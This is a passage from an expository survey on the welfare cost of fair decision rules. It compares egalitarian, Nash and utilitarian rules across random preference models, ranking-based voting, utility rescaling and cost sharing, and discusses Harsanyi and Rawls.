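In the two-camp profile, the loss does not depend on the number of agents. With camps of 60% and 40%, the egalitarian rule loses 17% of the welfare and the Nash rule 13%, whether the group has ten members or ten million. Likes decided by independent coin tosses average out across agents, but likes within a camp do not, because its members share them for a common reason. A larger group only fixes the camps' proportions more precisely.

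Real camps are less uniform, so suppose that each agent departs from her camp's opinion of each alternative with some probability. If that probability is 10%, a member of the camp that favours a likes a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. The table gives the loss for very large groups split 60/40 between the two camps, after removing agents who like neither alternative.

| Chance of departing from the camp | Egalitarian | Nash | Conditional utilitarian |
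|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| 25% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The loss disappears only in the last row, where an agent's camp no longer affects its preferences. In the other rows, adding agents brings the profile closer to the population they come from, and the welfare ratio approaches that population's ratio. This ratio is 1 when all alternatives are equally popular, as they are by definition under impartial culture.

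The differences between the random models of Michorzewski and colleagues have the same cause. Under their impartial culture model, the Nash rule lost 3% with 1,000 agents, and this loss would keep shrinking as the group grew. In their square model, the rule lost 14%, and the loss would not disappear with more agents because central alternatives would stay more popular.

Fairness may cost less welfare in real votes than in these examples. Aziz and colleagues cite Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), who analysed some participatory budgeting data and found that outcomes in the core often also maximised welfare. This suggests that real elections can avoid such losses, although a handful of datasets cannot show how often they do.

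### Private items

When a group divides items that cannot be split, the egalitarian loss can vanish for a different reason. The egalitarian allocation maximises the lowest total value that any agent receives, and in the worst case its price of fairness can approach 1 as the number of agents grows. In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) instead assume that agents' values for each item are drawn independently from one distribution. They prove that the price of fairness then tends to 0 in probability under two sets of conditions, one for many agents and one for many items.

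When $N$ agents share $N$ items, one each, we can link each agent to every item she values at or above some threshold. Everyone can receive an item worth at least that threshold exactly when the links allow a perfect matching, which pairs each agent with a different item. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that a perfect matching almost surely exists if the chance of a link is slightly above $\ln N/N$, and almost surely does not exist if it is slightly below. For 1,000 agents, $\ln N/N$ is 0.7%, so each agent can have an item from about the top 0.7% of her range of values.

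If values are uniform between 0 and 1, everyone then gets at least about 0.993. Giving each item to whoever values it most produces the highest possible total, which averages 0.999 per agent, so the egalitarian rule loses less than 1%. With several items per agent, the same matching works separately on each batch of $N$ items.

How fast the loss disappears depends on how extreme the values can be. For exponentially distributed values, the worst-off of 1,000 agents gets about 4.97, while the highest possible average is about 7.49. The average is therefore at least about 0.66 of the maximum, and with a million agents this lower bound rises only to 0.78. The actual ratios are higher, because most agents get more than the minimum. For distributions with heavier tails, such as the Pareto distribution, a value in the top $1/N$ exceeds one in the top $\ln N/N$ by a factor that grows with $N$, and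 Glazner and Leshem's theorem on the loss with many agents does not apply.

When the number of agents is fixed and the number of items grows, the allocation with the highest total welfare becomes almost egalitarian. This allocation gives every item to the agent who values it most. Since all agents draw their values from the same distribution, each wins about an equal share of the items, and their totals are nearly equal. The argument requires only that the distribution has a finite mean and variance.

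When agents share one outcome and each likes each alternative with probability one half, a large group loses little from fairness because even the best outcome is mediocre. With 1,000 agents and ten alternatives, the utilitarian rule satisfies only 52% of the group, and a fair mixture gives the average agent almost as much. Private division is more like a shared choice with few agents and many alternatives, and in both the fair outcome is excellent for everyone. Each item has to please only its owner, and ten agents can divide ten items in $10^{10}$ ways. Each way counts as one alternative for the whole group, so an outcome that suits everybody is likely to exist.

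The result can fail when agents differ, as it can when agents form camps over shared outcomes. Suppose agent 1 values every item at 10 and agent 2 values every item at 1. The utilitarian allocation gives everything to agent 1. The egalitarian allocation gives agent 1 about one item in 11, which makes the two agents' totals about equal but yields only about 0.18 of the utilitarian welfare. Adding more such items does not improve this ratio. Glazner and Leshem leave dependent values, and values that follow different distributions for different agents, to future work.

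### Dividing a random object

An average loss can also settle at a constant. *On the fair division of a random object* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy, 2019) considers a manager who must share out one object, such as a newly arrived job, before knowing what will come next. The manager knows only how much each agent values this object relative to that agent's average value for an object. Fairness requires that each of the $n$ agents expect at least $1/n$ of what she would get if she received every object.

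The Top-Heavy rule favours the agents with the highest relative values as far as this condition allows. With two agents, it gives the whole object to one of them if her relative value is at least twice the other's. Otherwise they share it, for example 75% and 25% when their relative values are 1.2 and 0.8.

In the worst case, the rule keeps $(2\sqrt{n}-1)/n$ of the highest possible welfare, or 19% for 100 agents. The 2011 bound for the Nash rule has the same formula. With independent values that are uniform between 0 and 1, the rule keeps 97% for two agents and approaches 76% as the number of agents grows. With exponential values, the limit is 35%. A simpler rule that shares the object in proportion to relative values keeps 67% in the uniform case, but in the exponential case its ratio falls towards zero, roughly as $2/\ln n$.

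These losses arise because the manager doesn't know how the agents' values are distributed. If all agents draw their values independently from the same distribution, giving each object to whoever values it most is already fair, because each agent wins equally often and only when her value is highest. A manager who knew the values were distributed this way could use that rule and lose nothing. But the Top-Heavy rule must also protect an agent whose value never changes, because the manager cannot tell from one object whether any agent is like that. In a large group, someone else would nearly always value the object more than she does, yet she is still entitled to her $1/n$ share.

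## Choosing one alternative outright

Some decisions do not allow a mixture of alternatives. A town that needs one bridge has to pick one site, and a committee that needs a director has to appoint one person. In these cases, a fair rule can only compare individual alternatives.

If agents only like or dislike each alternative, the egalitarian rule loses no welfare here. Each alternative gives its supporters a utility of 1 and everyone else 0, so the rule picks the one with the fewest zeros, which is the one with the most supporters. The Nash rule needs a tie-breaker, because the product is 0 for every alternative that anyone dislikes. Large losses appear once utilities are graded, so that they can take any value between 0 and 1.

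### A near-total loss with two alternatives

Suppose 100 agents choose between a and b. Alternative a gives 99 of them utility 1 and the last one 0. Alternative b gives everyone 0.01. The lowest utility is 0 under a and 0.01 under b, so the egalitarian choice is b. Total utility is then 1, compared with 99 under a. If b gave everyone a millionth, the egalitarian choice would still be b, so the welfare ratio can be arbitrarily close to 0. Alternative b also has the higher product of utilities, since the product under a is 0.

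With mixtures, the worst-case ratios for 100 agents were 0.04 for the egalitarian rule and 0.19 for the Nash rule. Those bounds assume that the set of achievable utilities is convex and that every agent has the same highest achievable utility. The example violates both assumptions.

Allowing mixtures would not change the egalitarian outcome here. The last agent gets at most 0.01 from any alternative, and giving a any share of the budget would reduce that, so the whole budget would still go to b. Under the Nash rule, a would get about 99% of the budget and 99% of the welfare would be kept, because the rule doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utility.

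If the last agent's utilities are rescaled so that her best outcome also counts as 1, she values b at 1 and a at 0, while the other 99 value b at 0.01 and a at 1. The outright egalitarian choice is still b, for a total utility of 1.99 out of a possible 99. With mixtures, the egalitarian rule would split the budget almost evenly between a and b. Everyone would then have about 0.50, and the ratio of total utility to the maximum would be 0.51.

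Bertsimas and colleagues give a two-player example in which convexity is the only assumption that fails. Either player can take everything, giving utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1), or they can split the resources, giving (ε, ε) with ε small. Both fair rules pick the split and lose a fraction 1 − 2ε of the maximum total utility. If the players could toss a coin for everything, each would have an expected utility of 1/2, and the total would be 1, the maximum. A practical case is choosing transmission power in a wireless network with severe interference.

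The proof of the egalitarian bound fails here because it requires weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, adding up to 1, such that $\gamma_1 u_1 + \gamma_2 u_2 \le \varepsilon$ for every outcome. The outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) limit each weight to at most ε, which is impossible when ε is below 1/2. The proof of the Nash bound fails because it requires $\sum_i v_i/u_i \le n$ for every other outcome $v$. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is 1/ε, which exceeds $n = 2$ when ε is below 1/2.

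### How much the product depends on exact zeros

If the last agent in the example gets 0.001 from a instead of 0, the egalitarian choice is still b. The product is now 0.001 for a and $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$ for b, so the product choice switches to a and loses no welfare.

A floor on utilities therefore protects total welfare much more under the product choice than under the egalitarian choice. Suppose every utility is between 0.1 and 1. The egalitarian choice can still lose almost 90% of the highest total. For example, if a gives 99 agents 1 and the last one 0.1, while b gives everyone 0.11, the egalitarian choice is b. The product choice always keeps at least about 54%. Its average utility is at least its geometric mean, which is at least the geometric mean of the alternative with the highest total. For numbers between 0.1 and 1, the geometric mean is at least 1/1.86, or about 54%, of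 the average.

In the worst case for this floor, alternative a gives about 68 of 100 agents a utility of 0.1 and the other 32 a utility of 1, while b gives everyone 0.21. The product rule chooses b, although the totals are 38.8 for a and 21 for b. The product rule rejects the alternative with the higher total only if a large part of the group does badly under it, whereas one such agent can be enough for the egalitarian rule to reject it. The guarantee weakens as the floor drops, and with a floor of 0.01 it is only 12% of the maximum total.

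### Expected welfare when utilities are random

If each agent's utility for each alternative is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, we can calculate the expected welfare of the egalitarian choice exactly.

For a single alternative, the chance that all $n$ utilities exceed $t$ is $(1-t)^n$. The highest of the $m$ minimums is therefore at most $t$ with probability $(1-(1-t)^n)^m$. Let $T$ be the expected value of this highest minimum. With $s = 1 - t$,

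$$T = 1 - I_m, \qquad I_m = \int_0^1 (1-s^n)^m\,ds.$$

Integrating by parts gives $I_m = nm\,(I_{m-1} - I_m)$, so $I_m = \frac{nm}{nm+1}\,I_{m-1}$. Since $I_0 = 1$,

$$T = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} \frac{nj}{nj+1}.$$

The egalitarian choice looks only at the minimums. If the winning minimum is $t$, the other $n-1$ utilities are still independent and uniform between $t$ and 1, with an average of $(1+t)/2$. The expected total is therefore

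$$T + (n-1)\,\frac{1+T}{2} = \frac{n-1}{2} + \frac{n+1}{2}\,T.$$

With one alternative, $T$ is $1/(n+1)$ and the total is $n/2$, as it should be.

The total utility of a given alternative has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n/12}$, and is close to normally distributed unless the group is very small. The utilitarian choice therefore has an expected total of about

$$\frac{n}{2} + e_m\sqrt{\frac{n}{12}},$$

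where $e_m$ is again the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal draws. For five alternatives it is 1.163.

A similar estimate works for the product choice, which maximises the sum of the logarithms. The logarithm of a uniform utility has standard deviation 1, and its covariance with the utility itself is 1/4. An alternative whose sum of logarithms is one standard deviation ($\sqrt{n}$) above average therefore has a total utility about $\sqrt{n}/4$ above average. The expected total for the product choice is about $n/2 + e_m\sqrt{n}/4$. The actual value is slightly higher in small groups, for example 5.97 for ten agents where the estimate gives 5.92.

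The table gives the results for five alternatives, with exact values for two agents.

| Agents | Utilitarian total | Product total | Egalitarian total | Product ratio | Egalitarian ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 6.06 | 5.97 | 5.59 | 0.985 | 0.922 |
| 20 | 11.50 | 11.35 | 10.62 | 0.986 | 0.923 |
| 100 | 53.36 | 52.95 | 50.64 | 0.992 | 0.949 |
| 1,000 | 510.6 | 509.2 | 500.6 | 0.997 | 0.980 |

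Each ratio divides one average by another, whereas the simulations with approval preferences averaged the welfare ratios of individual profiles. The two measures nearly coincide in large groups, because the best possible total barely varies from one profile to the next.

### Why groups of about 14 lose most

The egalitarian ratio is lowest with about 14 agents, at 0.921. With two agents, the minimum is one of only two utilities, so an alternative with a high minimum usually has a high total too. With 100 agents, the minimum is one agent's utility and gives almost no information about the other 99.

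The formulas make this precise. As $n$ grows, the expected total of the egalitarian choice settles at a fixed distance above $n/2$, namely

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m\right),$$

which is 0.64 for five alternatives. The advantage of the utilitarian choice over $n/2$ keeps growing in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The gap between the two is 0.5 with ten agents, 2.7 with 100 and 10 with 1,000. But the total itself grows in proportion to $n$, so the gap eventually shrinks as a share of it, as it did with independent likes. By then the egalitarian choice is hardly better than a random pick.

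The worst-off agent gains little in return. With 20 agents, her expected utility is 0.106 under the egalitarian choice, compared with 0.048 for a typical alternative. With 100 agents, it is 0.023, compared with 0.010. In a large group, someone will almost certainly dislike whichever of the five alternatives is chosen. A mixture would help the worst-off agent far more, since she could get some utility from each alternative in it.

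More alternatives widen the gap at first. With 20 agents, the egalitarian ratio is 0.95 for two alternatives, 0.92 for five and 0.90 for fifty. Only an enormous number of alternatives would bring the ratio back towards 1, because all 20 agents would then value one of them highly.

The product choice never loses more than about 1.5% in the table. Its sum of logarithms includes every agent's utility, so it reflects differences in the total that the minimum does not. The loss is much smaller than in the worst case, which needs a popular alternative that gives some agents utilities at or extremely near zero, and a rival that gives all agents nearly equal, mediocre utilities. Independent uniform draws almost never produce that combination.

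### Rules that see only rankings

Most elections ask voters for a favourite or a ranking rather than numerical utilities, which hides how strongly they feel. Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, describes an election in which just over half of the voters slightly prefer one candidate and the rest strongly prefer the other. For instance, 51 voters might value the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.5, while 49 value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The first candidate wins the vote with a total utility of 30.6, although the second would have produced 74.5.

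In *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) assume that all utilities are independent draws from one known continuous distribution. They prove that, among rules that use only rankings, the one with the highest expected total utility is always a scoring rule, which gives an alternative a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. The right number of points for a position is the expected utility of an alternative that an agent ranks there. Given the rankings, an alternative's expected total utility is the sum of these expected utilities over the agents, so the alternative with the most points has the highest expected total utility.

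For uniform utilities and five alternatives, the expected utilities from first place to last are 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. These are equally spaced, so the best rule is the Borda rule, which gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The general theorem in *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) leads to the same conclusion and does not require an agent's utilities for different alternatives to be independent.

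The best points for each position depend on how utilities are distributed. If high utilities are more common than low ones, an agent's top few alternatives are usually close in value, so the best rule mainly separates the bottom positions. In the extreme, this becomes negative voting, where each voter names only her least preferred alternative and the alternative named least often wins. If low utilities are more common, the best rule is closer to plurality voting, which counts only first places.

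### The egalitarian standard with rankings

Apesteguia and colleagues also derive the exact rankings-only rule that maximises the expected utility of the worst-off agent. In general it is not a scoring rule, because a scoring rule counts each ballot separately, whereas the effect of one ballot on the expected minimum utility depends on the others. For example, one agent ranking an alternative second-to-last lowers its expected minimum utility a lot if everyone else ranks it first, but hardly at all if several others rank it last.

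To get a simpler rule, they replace the distribution of utility at each position with an exponential distribution with the same mean. The best rule is then again a scoring rule, with the utilitarian points shifted towards negative voting. For uniform utilities and five alternatives, the points, scaled to run from 0 to 1, are as follows.

| Position | Borda | Approximate egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
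| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Last | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two agents both rank alternative a third, while one ranks alternative b first and the other ranks it last. The Borda rule scores a and b equally, and their expected total utilities are also equal. The approximate egalitarian rule gives 1.67 points to a and 1 to b. This is the right order, since the worse-off agent's expected utility is 0.39 under a and 0.17 under b.

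The approximation gets worse as the group grows. In a large group the lowest utility is close to 0, and an agent's second-to-last alternative is very unlikely to give her a utility that low. With 100 agents, the exact rule therefore comes close to counting only last places, but the approximate rule still penalises a second-to-last place substantially.

For large electorates with uniform utilities, Weber gives the share of the possible gain in total utility over a random pick that a rule captures. With $m$ alternatives, this share is $\sqrt{m/(m+1)}$ for the Borda rule and $\sqrt{3m}/(m+1)$ for plurality voting. The next table converts these shares into welfare ratios for 100 agents and five alternatives. Negative voting matches plurality voting because the uniform distribution is symmetric. The figure for the approximate egalitarian rule comes from the same method.

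| Choice | Information used | Ratio of expected totals |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | rankings | 0.995 |
| Highest product | utilities | 0.992 |
| Approximate egalitarian scoring | rankings | 0.989 |
| Plurality or negative voting | rankings | 0.978 |
| Highest minimum | utilities | 0.949 |

Egalitarian rules that use only rankings lose less total utility than the egalitarian choice made with known utilities. Rankings alone don't identify the worst-off agent, so these rules count how many agents rank each alternative near the bottom, and that count also gives some information about total utility. However, they protect the worst-off agent less. Negative voting gives the worst-off of the 100 agents an expected utility of about 0.013, compared with 0.023 when the utilities are known.

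There is some evidence that people lean towards this kind of rule. Ambühl and Bernheim (2024), in *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, studied people who choose for others and know only how those others rank the options. Most put more weight on sparing people their last choice than on giving them their first.

Rankings can also show how equally a result satisfies voters. In *Borda vs. Plurality Rule*, Klamler summarises work with Andreas Darmann and Daniel Eckert that bases each voter's satisfaction on the winner's position on her ballot. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone is equally satisfied. With three alternatives, the Borda winner spreads satisfaction more equally than the plurality winner. With four or more, the plurality winner sometimes spreads it more equally.

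### When rankings hide almost everything

The small losses in the last table depend on uniform utilities. Under that assumption, every alternative has an expected total of $n/2$ and none can exceed $n$, so even a random pick keeps at least half of the expected total of the best pick. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) also compares two expected totals, and shows that choosing from rankings alone can do badly on average when strong preferences are rare.

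In their example, each utility is 1 with probability $1/(nm)$ and 0 otherwise, so on average there is only one utility of 1 across all agents and alternatives. Indifferent agents still submit a full ranking, in random order, so the one real preference is at the top of one ballot among thousands of arbitrary ones. The best alternative has an expected total utility of at least 0.63, but with enough agents, no rule that uses only rankings can achieve an expected total above $4/m$. With 100 alternatives and about 2,800 agents, such a rule achieves at most about 6% of the best expected welfare.

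Asking each agent for one number avoids much of this loss. When all utilities are 0 or 1, Caragiannis and Fehrs give a method that asks each agent for her utility from a single alternative and keeps at least a constant fraction of the best expected total, however many agents and alternatives there are. For other distributions, a randomised version that also asks one question per agent guarantees a fraction that falls only logarithmically with the number of alternatives, if the utilities do not vary too widely around their mean.

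## What the welfare ratio depends on

When 1,000 agents with uniform random utilities choose one of five alternatives outright, the egalitarian choice has an expected total utility of 500.6, which is 98.0% of the utilitarian choice's 510.6. But a random pick has an expected total of 500, or 97.9%, so the high ratio is almost no evidence that the egalitarian rule chooses well.

### Where utility starts

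Adding 1 to every agent's utility for every alternative doesn't change the decision, but it raises the totals to 1,500.6 and 1,510.6 and the ratio to 99.3%. Adding 10 instead raises the ratio to 99.9%.

A welfare ratio is therefore meaningful only if zero utility is meaningful. With approval preferences, an agent has utility 0 when nothing goes to any alternative she likes. In bargaining, researchers usually set zero at what each party gets if the talks fail. On a satisfaction survey that runs from 0 to 10, zero is only the lowest available answer.

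The zero point also affects the Nash rule's choice. In the chess club, with six Tuesday members and four Thursday members, the rule gives Tuesday 60% of the weeks. Suppose every member also enjoys a newsletter, which is worth $c$ times as much to her as attending every week. The product of utilities becomes $(c+x)^6(c+1-x)^4$, where $x$ is Tuesday's share, and it is largest at $x = 0.6 + 0.2c$. With $c = 1$ Tuesday gets 80% of the weeks, and with $c = 2$ it gets all of them. When everyone's utility is already high, an extra meeting raises the utility of any member who can attend by a similar percentage, so the product ranks timetables much as the sum does.

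The newsletter doesn't change the egalitarian outcome, because it raises everyone's utility equally. If only the Thursday members received it and valued it half as much as full attendance, the egalitarian rule would give Tuesday 75% of the weeks instead of 50%.

### The share of the possible gain

Voting researchers avoid the problem by measuring from a random pick instead of from zero. Their score is

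$$\frac{W_{\text{rule}} - W_{\text{random}}}{W_{\text{max}} - W_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $W$ is an expected total. The utilitarian choice scores 1, a random pick scores 0, and anything worse than random scores below 0. A constant added to anyone's utility cancels out. Weber, in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978), called this score effectiveness. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, estimated it for seven voting systems under the name social-utility efficiency.

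With five alternatives, the egalitarian choice beats a random pick by about 0.64 in total utility, however large the group is. The utilitarian choice's gain over a random pick grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of agents, and reaches 10.6 with 1,000 agents. The egalitarian choice therefore achieves about 6% of the utilitarian gain with 1,000 agents, and about $1.91/\sqrt{n}$ of it in any large group.

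| Agents | Egalitarian: welfare ratio | Egalitarian: share of gain | Highest product: welfare ratio | Highest product: share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.922 | 56% | 0.985 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.949 | 19% | 0.992 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.980 | 6% | 0.997 | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.9999 | 87% |

For the egalitarian choice, the two measures move in opposite directions as the group grows, because the alternatives' totals become nearly equal while the minimum becomes less informative about those totals. The product choice's share of the gain converges to $\sqrt{3}/2$.

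The same score changes the picture for mixtures. In the simulations by Michorzewski and colleagues with 1,000 agents and ten alternatives, the egalitarian rule had an average ratio of 0.97 under impartial culture and 0.72 in the square. In both models it mostly split the budget evenly, which is what a random pick amounts to, so its share of the gain was about zero in both. The conditional utilitarian rule had ratios of 0.99 and 0.92, and captured roughly 70% of the gain in each model. (The estimate for impartial culture is rough, because the published averages have only two decimals.)

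The gain score has its own weakness, because it depends on which alternatives are listed. In the chess club, a random choice between Tuesday and Thursday gives five attendances a week on average. The best possible is 6. The Nash timetable gives 5.2, so it captures 20% of the gain, while the egalitarian timetable gives 5 and captures none. If the list also includes three evenings that nobody can attend, a random choice gives only two attendances on average. The Nash and egalitarian timetables then score 80% and 75%, although attendance under each is unchanged. Their welfare ratios are 0.87 and 0.83 with either list.

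### One scale for different people

A sum of utilities also needs a common unit. Economists often infer a person's utilities from her choices between lotteries. If she is indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or c, her utility for b is halfway between her utilities for a and c. That remains true if all her utilities double, so we cannot tell from her choices whether she cares more about the decision than her neighbour does. The usual remedy is to give each person's best outcome a utility of 1.

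Rescaling voters' utilities can change a rule's score without changing any vote. With two alternatives and uniform utilities, Weber found that a majority vote captures only 82% of the possible gain, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Merrill rescaled the utilities before scoring. If each voter's preferred alternative counts as 1 and the other as 0, the majority winner always has the highest total, so the score is 100%.

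*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* accepts rescaling each person's utilities to a maximum of 1 when the utilities only represent preferences, but not when they measure something directly comparable, such as minutes of delay, money or years of life. In its main example, kidney transplants, one patient might gain two years of healthy life from a kidney and another 20. Rescaling would hide this difference, which matters to a doctor trying to save the most life-years.

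Fair rules can lose far more welfare when utilities are not rescaled. Suppose each of ten agents likes only one alternative, which no one else likes. If each agent values her alternative at 1, total utility is 1 however the group divides the budget, so fair rules lose no welfare. If one agent values hers at 1,000 instead, the Nash rule still gives each alternative a tenth of the budget, because multiplying one agent's utilities by a constant doesn't change its outcome. Total utility is then 100.9 out of a possible 1,000, a welfare ratio of about 0.10.

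This is close to the worst that can happen with ten agents. The Nash rule gives every agent at least $1/n$ of her own maximum, so total utility is at least $1/n$ of the sum of the maximums. No outcome can exceed that sum, so the ratio is at least $1/n$. The manuscript proves that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to $1/n$ when one agent's maximum is much larger than the others'. Both results also hold for the egalitarian rule if it gives every agent the same fraction of her own maximum. The older bounds from Bertsimas and colleagues allowed the egalitarian ratio to fall to about 0.03 for ten agents, whereas the exact limit is 0.10.

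An egalitarian rule that equalised raw utilities would have no such lower bound. In the ten-agent example, it would allocate almost everything to the nine agents who value their alternatives at 1. All ten agents would then have a utility of 0.11, and the welfare ratio would be 0.001.

Moderate differences in agents' maximum utilities can also reduce the lowest possible ratio. For nine agents with equal maximums, that ratio is 0.56 under the Nash rule and 0.36 under the egalitarian rule. If one agent's maximum is ten times everyone else's, the manuscript's formulas give 0.20 for both.

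### An argument for adding up rescaled utilities

Some economists treat the sum of rescaled utilities as the right rule, not just a convenient measure. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) starts with an arbitrator who must award one indivisible item to one of two people. Under the Nash rule, the arbitrator tosses a coin. But in von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice under risk, the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes, so a coin toss between two awards cannot be better than both of them.

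Peitler turns this into two conditions. An outcome that is optimal without lotteries must remain optimal when lotteries become available, and any lottery between two optimal outcomes must also be optimal. Only one solution satisfies these conditions together with Pareto efficiency, equal treatment, independence from units and a weak consistency condition. It maximises the sum of utilities after rescaling each person's utility to 1 for their best outcome and 0 if the talks fail.

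The proof for two people starts with a problem whose only efficient outcomes give them utilities of $(1, x)$ and $(x, 1)$. Equal treatment means that both are optimal. When lotteries become available, both remain optimal and so does every lottery between them, and all of these have a total of $1 + x$. Now take any other problem whose highest rescaled total is $1 + x$. Its outcomes are a subset of those in the symmetric problem with lotteries. Under the consistency condition, removing outcomes does not change which of the remaining ones are optimal, as long as each person's best outcome has the same utility and at least one optimal outcome remains. The optimal outcomes in the smaller problem are therefore those with a total of $1 + x$.

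This solution does not protect minorities. Every member of the chess club already has a maximum of 1, so it chooses Tuesday every week. Peitler's argument therefore supports the benchmark in the welfare ratio and counts against the Nash and egalitarian rules.

Peitler attributes the common intuition that a coin toss is fairer than giving the item directly to one person to factors the theory sets aside. People may enjoy being treated evenly, in which case a public coin toss gives them more utility than a direct award. A coin is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. Peitler asks whether the toss would still seem better than a direct award if an unbiased arbitrator did it in secret.

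The secret coin is a good test for a single award, but a timetable is different because a Thursday member who gets 40% of the weeks actually plays in those weeks, without any randomising. Peitler's solution depends only on which utilities are achievable, so it treats a shared timetable and a lottery over timetables as the same problem. Someone who cares about how benefits are distributed in the end has a reason to treat them differently.

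Rescaling also makes the choice depend on outcomes that are not chosen. Suppose outcome a gives two people utilities of 5 and 2, and outcome b gives them 2 and 4. Dividing each person's utilities by that person's maximum (5 and 4) gives totals of 1.5 for a and 1.4 for b, so a wins. Adding a third outcome that gives them 10 and 0 doubles the first person's maximum, and the totals become 1.0 for a, 1.2 for b and 1.0 for the new outcome, so b wins. Peitler's consistency condition permits this switch because the first person's best outcome has changed.

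### When every outcome does harm

A town choosing a landfill site has only costs to share. Cookson and colleagues show that fairness rules for benefits cannot be applied to costs just by changing the sign. Maximising the product of costs would direct harm to the people who mind it most, while minimising it would leave one person with no cost, whatever happened to the others.

One definition of a fair share limits each agent's cost to $1/n$ of her lowest possible cost plus $(n-1)/n$ of her highest. Letting each agent choose $1/n$ of the mixture always achieves this. A stronger guarantee would limit her cost to $(n-1)/n$ of the lowest plus $1/n$ of the highest. This is possible for private chores, since each person can take on all of them $1/n$ of the time, but not for shared outcomes in general. Suppose each of three residents is unharmed by a different one of three sites and bears a cost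 of 1 from either of the other two. Some resident must then bear a cost of at least 2/3, while the stronger guarantee would limit her to 1/3.

Cookson and colleagues also propose two versions of the core for harmful outcomes. One limits the harm that a dissatisfied group may impose on outsiders, but it can violate the basic fair share. In their example, site 1 gives agents 1 and 2 costs of 1 and 0, and site 2 gives them costs of 1/2 and 1. This version allows only site 2, which is the worst outcome for agent 2 and has the higher total cost.

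The other version, the completion core, lets a group of $s$ agents control $s/n$ of the mixture and assumes that the rest of the mixture will be as bad as possible for each member of the group. It becomes the ordinary core if each agent's utility is her *saving*, her highest possible cost minus her actual cost. The Nash rule applied to savings therefore always satisfies the completion core.

We can also calculate a welfare ratio from savings, but it can differ greatly from the change in cost. Suppose site a costs one resident 1 and the other 99 nothing, while site b costs each of the 99 residents 1 and the lone resident nothing. A mixture divides the waste between the two sites.

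| Division of the waste | Total cost | Multiple of the lowest cost | Total saving | Welfare ratio of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at a (utilitarian) | 1 | 1 | 99 | 1.00 |
| 1% at b (Nash) | 1.98 | 1.98 | 98.02 | 0.99 |
| Half at each (egalitarian) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.51 |

The Nash division nearly doubles the total harm but keeps 99% of the savings. There is no general limit on how much fairness can multiply the total harm. If site a caused the lone resident a harm of only 0.01, her fair share would still require 1% of the waste to go to site b, and the total harm would rise from 0.01 to about 1.

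The savings ratio has a limit, but it measures savings from each agent's worst outcome, which can change with the list of sites. Adding a site that costs everyone 10 raises the egalitarian division's ratio from 0.51 to 0.95, even though nobody would choose that site. The increase in total cost is 49 units in both cases, so for harmful outcomes it is more informative than either ratio, as long as all costs are in the same unit.

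### Whether lost utility is a cost

Calling the lost utility a "price" assumes that higher total utility is better. If fairness is part of what makes an outcome good, the fair outcome may be better overall despite its lower total utility.

Total utility can include the members' own concern for fairness. Suppose all ten members of the chess club dislike an unfair timetable, so that always meeting on Tuesday lowers each member's utility by $f$. The Tuesday timetable's total is then $6 - 10f$, compared with 5.2 for the Nash timetable. If $f$ is more than 0.08, the Nash timetable has the higher total, and fairness appeared to reduce welfare only because the original utilities left out something the members care about.

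The deeper objection is that fairness matters even if nobody minds its absence. Someone who holds this view could judge outcomes by the product of utilities. The Nash rule then has no loss, because it maximises that product by definition, and the utilitarian timetable is the worst possible, because its four zero utilities make the product zero.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for maximising total utility in 1955. He assumed that the preferences of each member and of the group over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility then depends only on the members' utilities and, like theirs, must average over the outcomes of a lottery. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities does this, so a more equal distribution has no value beyond its effect on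 that sum.

Peter Diamond replied to Harsanyi in 1967 with the case of the indivisible item. A group that prefers tossing a coin for the item to giving it directly to either person violates Harsanyi's conditions, but Diamond thought this preference reasonable. Peitler's secret coin challenges that intuition. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights in the sum that the group should maximise. Equal weights require a common scale for people's utilities, which choices between lotteries cannot provide.

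Bertsimas and colleagues cite John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which argues for giving priority to the worst off, as a source of the egalitarian rule. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. Since they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions, he argued, they would make the worst one as good as possible. On this view, giving up a higher total that comes at the expense of the worst off is not a loss.

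Harsanyi answered that people in this situation should treat every position as equally likely and therefore maximise average utility. He also objected that absolute priority for the worst-off lets a trivial gain for one person outweigh any loss to everyone else. The egalitarian choice does this when it lowers 99 agents from a utility of 1 to 0.01 to raise one agent from 0 to 0.01. Rawls replied that he had proposed the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale decisions. He also measured people's positions by goods such as income and opportunities rather than by utility. His argument therefore gives little support to an egalitarian timetable for a chess club, though it has more force for distributing a country's income.

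## Committees, funded projects and repeated decisions

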